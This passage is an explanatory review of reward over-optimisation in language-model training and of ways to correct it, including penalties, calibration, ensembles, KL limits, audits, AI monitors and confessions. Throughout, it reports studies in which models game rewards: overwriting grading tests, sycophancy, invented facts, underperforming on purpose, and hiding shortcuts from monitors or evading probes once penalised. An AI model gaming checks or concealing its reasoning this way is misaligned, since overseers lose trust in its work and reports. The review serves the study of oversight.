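The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. More training data for the reward model raised true quality and reduced over-optimisation.

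The pattern persists with newer models. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini marking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps they tested the model on other medical questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, mark the same answers. For the largest model (8 billion parameters), the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72 percent. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. An overseer who kept subtracting the original 29 points would have reported a final score of 43 percent, when the stronger judge's score was about 28 percent.

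Yang and colleagues point out that a judge with a fixed bias would only shift the curve up or down, so it could not make the two curves move in opposite directions. The decline was steeper on science questions, where the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues found that true quality mostly levelled off instead of falling, which they attribute to the penalty for straying. They trained small Qwen and Llama models against reward models built on the same two families. By the end of training, 41 to 66 percent of the gain in score was inflation. In one run, the inflated share rose from 7 percent after 50 steps to 39 percent after 600, so a correction fitted at step 50 would have missed most of the later inflation.

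Which answers received inflated scores also depended on the reward model. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to answers with confident details, and models trained on its scores invented facts about nonexistent books, laws or companies in at least 97 percent of tests. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to answers that showed signs of diligence, such as advice on how to look something up. Models trained on its scores failed to answer 67 to 98 percent of ordinary factual questions.

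More data makes a reward model safer to optimise against, but the benefit grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter model label up to 300,000 pairs of answers and trained Qwen3 reward models on them. Their theory, which fitted the results closely, implies that the safe KL distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of labelled pairs. Ten times as many pairs allow about 2.3 more units of KL, which in best-of-n sampling means choosing from about ten times as many answers.

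Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh feedback as the model being trained changes. This slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

### Predicting the effect of a correction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, found a way to predict much of what a correction will do. For any feature of an answer, such as its length:

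change in the feature ≈ κ × covariance(feature, change in score)

The covariance is calculated across answers to the same prompt, and κ depends on how far training goes. If an overseer subtracts the same amount from every score, the covariance is zero and the formula predicts no change. A correction affects what the model learns only if it lowers the scores of some answers to a prompt more than others.

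They tested the formula by editing how much a reward model rewarded headings, lists, closing summaries and links to resources. The formula correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it gave a consistent forecast, and it explained 82 percent of the standardised change in headings, lists and length.

The formula predicted inflation less reliably as the run went on. Over steps 20 to 30, its ranking of six edited reward models by their effect on inflation almost matched the observed ranking, with a correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, so the edits that had looked best tended to be the worst. When the researchers instead replaced the reward model with one trained on more data, the early ranking held. A correction that works at first may therefore need checking later in the run.

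### Penalties for length and other features

A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each word or character, so it changes which answers to the same prompt score highest. But it penalizes useful explanation as much as padding. When Wang, Du and colleagues added such a penalty to the training of a Qwen model, AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 60.4 percent of the time, down from 66.6 percent without the penalty. Length accounted for about 22 percent of the inflation in this set-up, but longer answers from Qwen models also tended to be slightly better, so some of the reward the penalty removed was deserved.

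The cost is easier to measure in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. In the scheme that Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyse, a wrong answer scores 0 and a right one scores:

1 − γ × length

If the length penalty γ is 0.0001 per token (a word or part of a word), a correct solution of 10,000 tokens scores 0, the same as a wrong one. Without a length penalty, one of the trained models averaged about 11,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

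GRPO makes the penalty harsher on hard problems. Suppose only two of eight answers are right, and each of those is 4,000 tokens long. The six wrong answers get no length penalty, so the group's average penalty is equivalent to 1,000 tokens. Each right answer is then penalized as if it were 3,000 tokens too long, even though both right answers are the same length.

The table compares RLOO training with and without the length penalty for two 1.5-billion-parameter models. GSM8K is a test of school-level problems.

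| Model and test | Accuracy without penalty | With penalty | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, GSM8K | 85.1% | 76.1% | 1,921 → 421 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 23.3% | 11,202 → 10,160 |
| DeepScaleR, GSM8K | 87.2% | 77.2% | 1,424 → 224 |
| DeepScaleR, AIME 2025 | 30.8% | 27.5% | 7,994 → 6,437 |

The largest losses were on the easy test, although Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty suits easy problems better than hard ones. On that test, the penalty removed more than three-quarters of the text, apparently including steps that the models needed.

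Their own method compares the length of a right answer only with the lengths of other right answers, and weakens the penalty when few answers in the group are right. With this method, the first model scored 85.0 percent on GSM8K with 1,211 tokens and 26.5 percent on AIME. The second scored a point lower on AIME than it did when trained without a penalty. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) also relaxes its length penalty on hard problems, but keeps the full penalty for answers that run out of space.

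Longer reasoning isn't always better, so a length penalty sometimes rules out right answers and sometimes wrong ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy in mathematics and code peaked at an intermediate length. *Re²* (2026) compared 128 answers to each problem and found that longer ones were less often right. Many went wrong in the first fifth of the text and rarely recovered, so shortening them would not have made them correct. According to *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length matters mainly on questions that a model gets right between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. On these, reasoning much shorter or longer than the average correct answer did worse.

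Penalties for other features can be just as hard to set. Wang, Zhang and colleagues removed the formatting from about 18,500 answers and rescored them. The figures below are in standard deviations.

| Formatting removed | Fall in reward model's score | Fall in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Headings and bold text | 0.174 | 0.313 |
| List markers | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| Both | 0.485 | 0.216 |

The reward model overvalued formatting as a whole but undervalued headings and bold text in answers that also had lists. A penalty on headings alone would have further lowered the scores of answers whose headings were already undervalued. Separate penalties for the two features would have removed a total of only 0.20 of the 0.485 that the reward model added for both together.

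Editing a reward can have large side effects. In two cases where researchers lowered the reward for headings and raised it for closing summaries, 48 percent of answers in one and 30 percent in the other were hitting the length limit by step 200, compared with 2 to 3 percent under the unedited reward.

Some methods train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a length correction did not prevent over-optimisation in these methods either, and may have made it worse.

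### Calibrating rewards by length

An overseer can estimate how much a particular reward model favours length instead of choosing a fixed penalty. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) fit a smooth curve to the average score at each length, then subtract from each answer's score the fitted average for its length. The method needs no new labels or retraining, and they calibrated 300,000 scores in 30 seconds.

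Calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02 across 33 reward models. A fixed penalty of one point per 1,000 characters reduced the correlation only to 0.21, because the penalty was too weak for some reward models and made others prefer short answers. Training with calibrated scores instead of the original ones raised a Llama model's win rate by about 9.5 percentage points and a Gemma model's by about 7.

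Those were length-controlled win rates, which use a regression to remove the effect of length from an AI judge's preferences. This measure favours a training method that also discounts length. But calibration also reduced how much training lowered the models' scores on eight standard tests, which is more independent evidence that it helps.

The method assumes that true quality does not depend on length. Suppose that answers of 500 characters score 1.0 on average and answers of 2,000 characters score 2.0. A complete proof of 2,000 characters scores 2.3, and a 500-character sketch with a missing step scores 1.4. Calibration subtracts the average score for each length, which leaves the proof with 0.3 and the sketch with 0.4, so training would favour the sketch. If longer answers deserved 0.6 of the extra point, the overseer should have subtracted only 0.4 from the proof, which would then have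 scored 1.9 to the sketch's 1.4.

### Marking down uncertain scores

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. If they disagree, at least one must be wrong, so an overseer can treat disagreement as a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways of combining the scores: their average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

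Suppose all five reward models score answer A at 0.8, while four score answer B at 1.0 and the fifth scores it at 0.2. The penalty below is 0.5 times the variance, the multiple that worked best for best-of-n in their tests.

| | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Answer B | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

Averaging still ranks B first, but the other two methods rank A first. In the experiments, those two prevented over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning they reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without a noticeable loss of performance.

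Later evidence is less encouraging. Wang, Du and colleagues trained a model on the lower of the scores from two reward models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. The model's answers grew to 728 tokens and its win rate fell to 61.4 percent, below the 66.6 percent it achieved with one reward model. They tried only two reward models, so a larger ensemble might do better. But no ensemble can detect an error that all its members make, and reward models trained on the same data are likely to share some errors. An ensemble also penalises good answers if they are unusual enough that its members disagree about them.

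*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model, because running several takes extra memory and computing time. Yang and colleagues avoid that extra computation by ignoring a random 30 to 50 percent of the judge's criteria at each training step, so no trick raises the score every time. They use the same selection for every answer to a prompt. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model finished at about 53 percent as scored by the stronger judge, compared with 46 percent without the change. Its score still fell by at least 16 points from its peak. When an important criterion is left out, an answer whose main strength is meeting it gets no credit for doing so.

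### Penalties for straying from the starting model

A KL penalty lowers an answer's reward according to how much more likely the answer has become since training began:

reward = score − β × log(current probability / starting probability)

If β is 0.05 and an answer has become 100 times as likely, the penalty lowers its score by 0.23 points. This discourages tricks that the reward model overrates, but an excellent answer that the starting model almost never gave loses just as much. The penalty therefore limits how much a model can improve as well as how much it can inflate its score.

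In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. True quality depended on how far the model had moved, whether or not a penalty had slowed it. Wang, Du and colleagues found that true quality fell from its peak by at most 0.007 standard deviations when β was 0.01 or 0.05, and by 0.067 when β was 0.001.

Coste and colleagues found that a KL penalty with a β of 0.01 was enough to prevent over-optimisation when they used an ensemble of reward models. With a single reward model they needed 0.2, and performance suffered considerably. Raising β twentyfold has the same effect as cutting every score by 95 percent, according to the formula for the ideal end point. A uniform cut can therefore restrain over-optimisation, but only if it is large enough to suppress most useful learning as well.

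Even a strong KL penalty can fail if a reward model makes rare but enormous errors. Suppose the starting model gives a worthless answer one time in a million, and the reward model overrates that answer by 10,000 points. Raising its frequency to one in a thousand adds about 10 points to the average score but only about 0.006 to the KL divergence. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when such errors are common enough, a model can reach any average score without becoming more useful than it was at the start. They warn that future sources of reward might make such errors, though the reward models they tested did not seem to.

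## What happens when individual rewards are audited during training?

An audit can change one answer's score without changing the others, whereas a strong KL penalty or a very large cut holds back good answers along with overrated ones. In the earlier example of four answers to one prompt, correcting the inflated score from 1.0 to 0.5 was enough to reverse what the model learned.

Auditing adds a step to the training loop. Before the algorithm updates the model, the overseer selects some of the scored answers and has people, tests or a stronger model check them. The overseer can select answers at random, or choose those with the highest scores or those whose scores are uncertain or differ between scorers.

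If an audit finds an inflated score, the overseer can correct it, subtract a penalty as well, or drop the answer from training. The overseer can also retrain the reward model on the audited answers. Retraining is the closest equivalent to extrapolation in Medicare, because it changes the scores of answers that nobody checked.

### How many answers need checking?

Suppose that an inflated answer scores 1.0 but deserves 0.5, and that the model could have written an honest answer scoring 0.6. If the overseer audits a share a of all answers, always finds the truth and only corrects the score, the inflated answer earns on average:

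1.0 − 0.5a

This average falls below 0.6 only when the overseer audits more than 80 percent of answers. If the overseer also subtracts a penalty of 3, the average becomes 1.0 − 3.5a, and auditing about 11 percent of answers is enough to bring it below 0.6. As with insurers, a larger penalty makes up for a lower chance of detection.

Real auditors miss some inflated answers and wrongly accuse some honest ones. Let d be the share of inflated answers that an audit catches, e the share of honest answers that it wrongly flags, and F the penalty. If a wrongly flagged answer loses as much as an inflated one, honesty pays when:

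a > 0.4 / [(d − e) × (0.5 + F)]

| Auditor | Audit rate needed, correction only | With a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 80% | 11% |
| Misses 10% of inflated answers | 89% | 13% |
| Misses 30% | Not achievable | 16% |
| Misses 30%, wrongly flags 10% of honest answers | Not achievable | 19% |
| Misses 50%, wrongly flags 10% | Not achievable | 29% |

False accusations barely raise the audit rate, but the penalty lowers the reward for a wrongly flagged honest answer from 0.6 to −2.9, and training then makes that answer less likely. If the auditor tends to flag unusual but good answers, the model will learn to avoid them, even though honest answers get higher rewards than dishonest ones on average.

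These figures apply to methods such as RLOO, but GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which cancels much of a large penalty. In the example of four answers, the inflated one has an advantage of +1.73 if nobody checks it and −1.73 if an audit catches it, whether its score drops to 0.5 or to −2.5. So the overseer has to catch it half the time, whatever the penalty. A larger penalty helps more when the honest answers' scores differ from each other.

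Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, give a similar calculation for an actual training run. They trained a small Qwen3 model on programming problems, where it could cheat by overwriting the tests that graded its code. Passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5. A monitor checked every answer and subtracted 3 points from those it flagged. If the monitor is right 90 percent of the time, the average rewards are:

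cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The 0.35 is the model's success rate at about the time cheating usually began. By the same formula, honest attempts are no longer worthwhile if the monitor's accuracy falls below about 83 percent. With a 90 percent accurate monitor, they are no longer worthwhile if the model solves fewer than 20 percent of the problems, which is about its initial success rate. An overseer can therefore make honesty more rewarding by including easier problems. Even without a monitor, only 60 percent of runs on an easier set ended in cheating, compared with all runs on the hard set.

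### Choosing which answers to check

Developers who lack an answer key sometimes reward whichever answer a model gives most often. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics this way but supplied the correct answer for 20 percent of the problems. Each supplied answer corrects the scores of every attempt at that problem. The table shows average accuracy on six other mathematics tests.

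| Correct answers supplied during training | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| For 20% of problems, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| For 20%, chosen by the researchers' method | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| For all problems | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Checking a random 20 percent of problems barely helped, because the model kept learning from false rewards on the other 80 percent. As it learned from them, its most common answer was wrong more often, which produced more false rewards.

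The researchers' method predicts which problems have a wrong majority answer and how much a correction would change the advantages. Suppose three of four attempts give the same wrong answer. A correction reverses all four advantages if the fourth attempt is right, but only sets them to zero if it is also wrong, so a check is less useful in the second case. The method also drops unchecked problems that look unreliable. Some of the gain probably comes from this, since the other selection methods also did better when the researchers trained only on checked problems.

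Another approach is to check cases unfamiliar to the reward model. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) sent such comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger but slower judge. On a benchmark designed to expose style bias, the reward model alone picked the better answer 68.0 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 81.9 percent when the judge decided the 44 percent of comparisons where the reward model was least certain, and to 77.1 percent when it decided the same number chosen at random. The judge alone would have scored 88.1 percent.

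The gains in training were much smaller. Xu and colleagues trained a Llama model and had the judge decide the most uncertain 18 percent of comparisons, about 21,000 in all. The model's win rate on a test of open-ended questions was 29.8 percent, compared with 28.5 percent when the judge decided a similar number chosen at random and 28.1 percent with no checks. Selecting by uncertainty also misses cases where the reward model is confident but wrong.

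Checking high scores can reveal some of those cases, at least once the model has learned to exploit the reward. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, examined answers that a reward model scored above 0.85. In their sample, 303 of 305 programming answers had gamed the tests. On questions that tested sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy, 74 of 106 answers had inflated scores.

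A high score alone is not evidence of inflation. In a balanced set of 1,000 high-scoring answers, the genuine ones averaged 0.91 and the inflated ones 0.89, so cutting every high score would have penalised both equally. As in Medicare, audits that target likely errors are a poor basis for estimating average inflation.

### Correcting, penalising, dropping or retraining

Beigi and colleagues trained an AI auditor that reads the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. One model learned to write overrated answers while the auditor learned to recognise them. The researchers then used the auditor in ordinary training and corrected every score:

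corrected score = original score × (auditor's confidence that the answer is genuine)^γ

The exponent γ was 2 or 3. The auditor's average confidence was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for inflated ones. With γ = 2, squaring these averages leaves 79 percent of a genuine answer's score and 4 percent of an inflated one's, close to what the researchers measured. In the earlier example, the inflated answer's score would fall from 1.0 to about 0.04, and the honest one's from 0.6 to about 0.48.

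The auditor wrongly flagged 4 to 7 percent of genuine answers and missed 5 to 9 percent of inflated ones. It also changed the order of the genuine answers, so some good answers probably lost reward to weaker ones. The table shows results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Gamed the programming tests | Solved the problem on hidden tests | Sycophantic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
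| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% | 34.1% |
| No correction | 56.9% | 37.1% | 67.6% |
| KL penalty | 43.7% | 34.8% | 53.8% |
| Retrained reward model | 32.3% | 36.8% | 43.1% |
| Auditor on every answer | 18.4% | 38.4% | 36.4% |

The retrained reward model learned from the same overrated answers as the auditor, but it reduced gaming less. Beigi and colleagues say this is because retraining is a one-time fix that a model can eventually work around. But they didn't update the auditor during this training either, so in a longer run the model might have found the auditor's weaknesses too.

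Wong and colleagues found such weaknesses in their monitors. They tested AI judges and probes (small classifiers that read the trained model's activations). Both were accurate before training, but most runs that used them still ended in cheating. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well or better, even when they were less accurate.

Suppose an auditor checks every answer, misses 10 percent of the inflated ones and applies the penalty of 3 to the rest. If the misses are random, every kind of inflated answer receives an average reward of −2.15. If the auditor always misses one kind and catches all the others, that kind receives 1.0 and the others receive −2.5. The overall average is still −2.15 if the missed kind makes up 10 percent of inflated answers, but training will favour that kind, so its share will grow and the auditor's accuracy will fall.

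Light or rare penalties did not stop the cheating. With the heaviest penalties, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40 percent of runs, because avoiding the monitor had become more rewarding than solving problems.

Dropping flagged answers teaches the model less about the monitor. When the monitor was a probe, this stopped the model from changing the activations that the probe read, but cheating that the probe already missed still spread. With AI judges, dropping flagged answers was no better than penalising them.

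*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports better results with reward penalties. Two detectors kept cheating low across three runs and afterwards still recognised nearly all the cheating examples they were tested on. When the researchers instead trained the model directly to lower a detector's output, the detector raised no alarms by the end. At least one detector could still distinguish cheating text from other text, so a new alarm threshold might have made it work again. The examples did not come from the trained models, so the detectors might have missed new kinds of cheating.

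Wong and colleagues used their findings to improve monitoring on two other tasks. They chose a stronger judge, made it flag more answers and added easier problems. On medical questions, this lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by about 23 points compared with no monitoring, without reducing accuracy. On short biographies, where the model had learned to invent facts, the rate fell by 86 points.

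### Penalties that hide the evidence

An audit can also teach a model to hide inflation instead of avoiding it. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, compares the rewards for open and hidden cheating:

open cheating: v × (1 − p × d_open) − k

hidden cheating: v × (1 − p × d_hidden) − c − k

Here v is the reward for unpunished cheating, p is the chance that a detected cheat loses that reward, and the two d terms are the chances of detection. Cheating takes effort k, and hiding it takes a further c.

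Suppose that the reward for cheating, v, is 1, that hiding the cheating reduces the payoff by c = 0.1, and that auditors detect 90 percent of open cheating but only 30 percent of hidden cheating. With no penalty, open cheating earns 1.0 − k and hidden cheating earns 0.9 − k, so hiding has no benefit. If every detected cheat loses its reward, open cheating earns 0.1 − k and hidden cheating earns 0.6 − k, so hiding becomes the better option. Removing the reward for cheating, for example by repairing a faulty test, makes both unprofitable.

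*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar result from a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent during the run. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

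If shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. An overseer who counted mentions in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. The accident also made the model's reasoning less useful as evidence for auditors, who often read it to find out how a model reached an answer.

The audit rate needed can therefore rise during training. In the earlier example with a penalty of 3, the required rate is 13 percent when an audit catches 90 percent of inflated answers, but 38 percent when it catches only 30 percent. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that more training can make a model better at avoiding a monitor, and that improving the monitor does not remove the incentive to avoid it. Baum also warns that a model may learn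 to follow safety rules only in situations that resemble its safety training.

### Rewarding models for admitting shortcuts

An overseer could do fewer checks by asking the model what it did, but a reward based on the model's own report encourages it to inflate the report. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes a repair task in which the reward depended on reported results. After training, the reported score was close to its maximum, but the model completed less of the repair than before.

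In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model answers a request and then writes a "confession" that lists what the answer should have achieved and where it fell short. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. A model that admits to cheating keeps whatever reward the cheating earned, whereas an insurer that reports its own false diagnosis has to return the payment.

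In this system, honest confessions earn more reward than false ones if it is easier to prove a true confession than to pass off a false one. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming task that a model can solve 10 percent of the time but cheat on successfully 50 percent of the time, so cheating earns more reward. If a false confession would also fool the judge half the time, an honest one earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. This is likely, because a model that cheated can point to exactly what it did, and the judge has to verify only that.

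OpenAI tested this by using a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The requests set a word count for each sentence, and the judge counted badly. The model learned to write answers that merely looked compliant, and the judge became worse at catching them. But the model's confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures.

In broader tests with a version of GPT-5 Thinking, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases on average. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all answers, including those that followed the instructions. If the model broke instructions 40 percent of the time, it would have failed to confess 11 percent of the violations. That would still be far better than what Smyth and colleagues found in models without this training, where about 80 percent of reports on incomplete reviews did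 not disclose that the review was incomplete.

Most of the missed confessions came from confusion, such as when an instruction was ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. Confessions therefore work better for deliberate shortcuts than for errors the model shares with its scorer. A later round of training improved results on most of OpenAI's tests but appeared to worsen them on one that measured whether models admit to deliberately underperforming. Many of the apparent failures on that test were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain why.

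Confessions don't discourage cheating by themselves, since the inflated answer in the earlier example would still score 1.0. If the overseer used a confession to lower that score to 0.5, the model would have a reason to conceal the inflation. It is safer for the overseer to use confessions to find and repair faulty tests. Hochberg likewise finds that a reward for reporting does not prevent cheating on its own. A reward large enough to compete with hidden cheating may also encourage a model to report that a task it could have solved is impossible.

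Sometimes a clearer instruction is enough to prevent cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested seven models on programming tasks where a test contradicted the specification. Under the original instructions, five models cheated in 88 percent of the relevant trials. After the researchers added a sentence to clarify which took priority, no model cheated in 280 trials, and in 279 the model left the test failing and reported the conflict. This change required no audits or training, but the researchers had to know where the conflict was.

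### What the checks cost and what they miss

Human audits at the rates calculated above would take a lot of work. Wong and colleagues' programming runs each produced about 102,000 answers. Auditing 11 percent of them at five minutes each would take almost 1,000 hours of work per run.

AI audits take much less time. Xu and colleagues' judge made about 12,000 comparisons in 94 minutes, although the reward model needed only 9. An AI auditor can check every answer and correct its score before the model learns from it, whereas CMS began auditing its 2019 payments in 2025. In the earlier example, correction alone is enough if the overseer checks every answer and d − e is above 0.8. A false accusation then lowers an honest answer's score by 0.5 points instead of 3.5.

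The AI auditor may make the same mistakes as the scorer. Two auditors that each miss 10 percent of inflated answers will together miss 1 percent if their errors are independent, but 10 percent if they miss the same answers.

Wong and colleagues found that judges share weaknesses. In three of their runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43 percent. On the same answers, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 percent. The judges had performed about equally well before training, so an overseer could not have predicted from their earlier performance which would lose the least accuracy. The more capable judges generally lost less accuracy when used in training.

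An auditor can also be good at detecting one kind of inflation and poor at detecting another. Beigi and colleagues found that auditors trained on sycophancy or excessive length could detect both fairly well, but were only slightly better than chance at detecting gamed programming tests.

Just as laboratory results can expose a false medical record, evidence that neither the scorer nor the model controls can expose an inflated reward in training. Such evidence includes hidden tests, activity logs and people's verdicts on a random sample of answers. That sample has to include answers that the AI auditor passed, and people have to keep checking new answers as training changes what the model writes.
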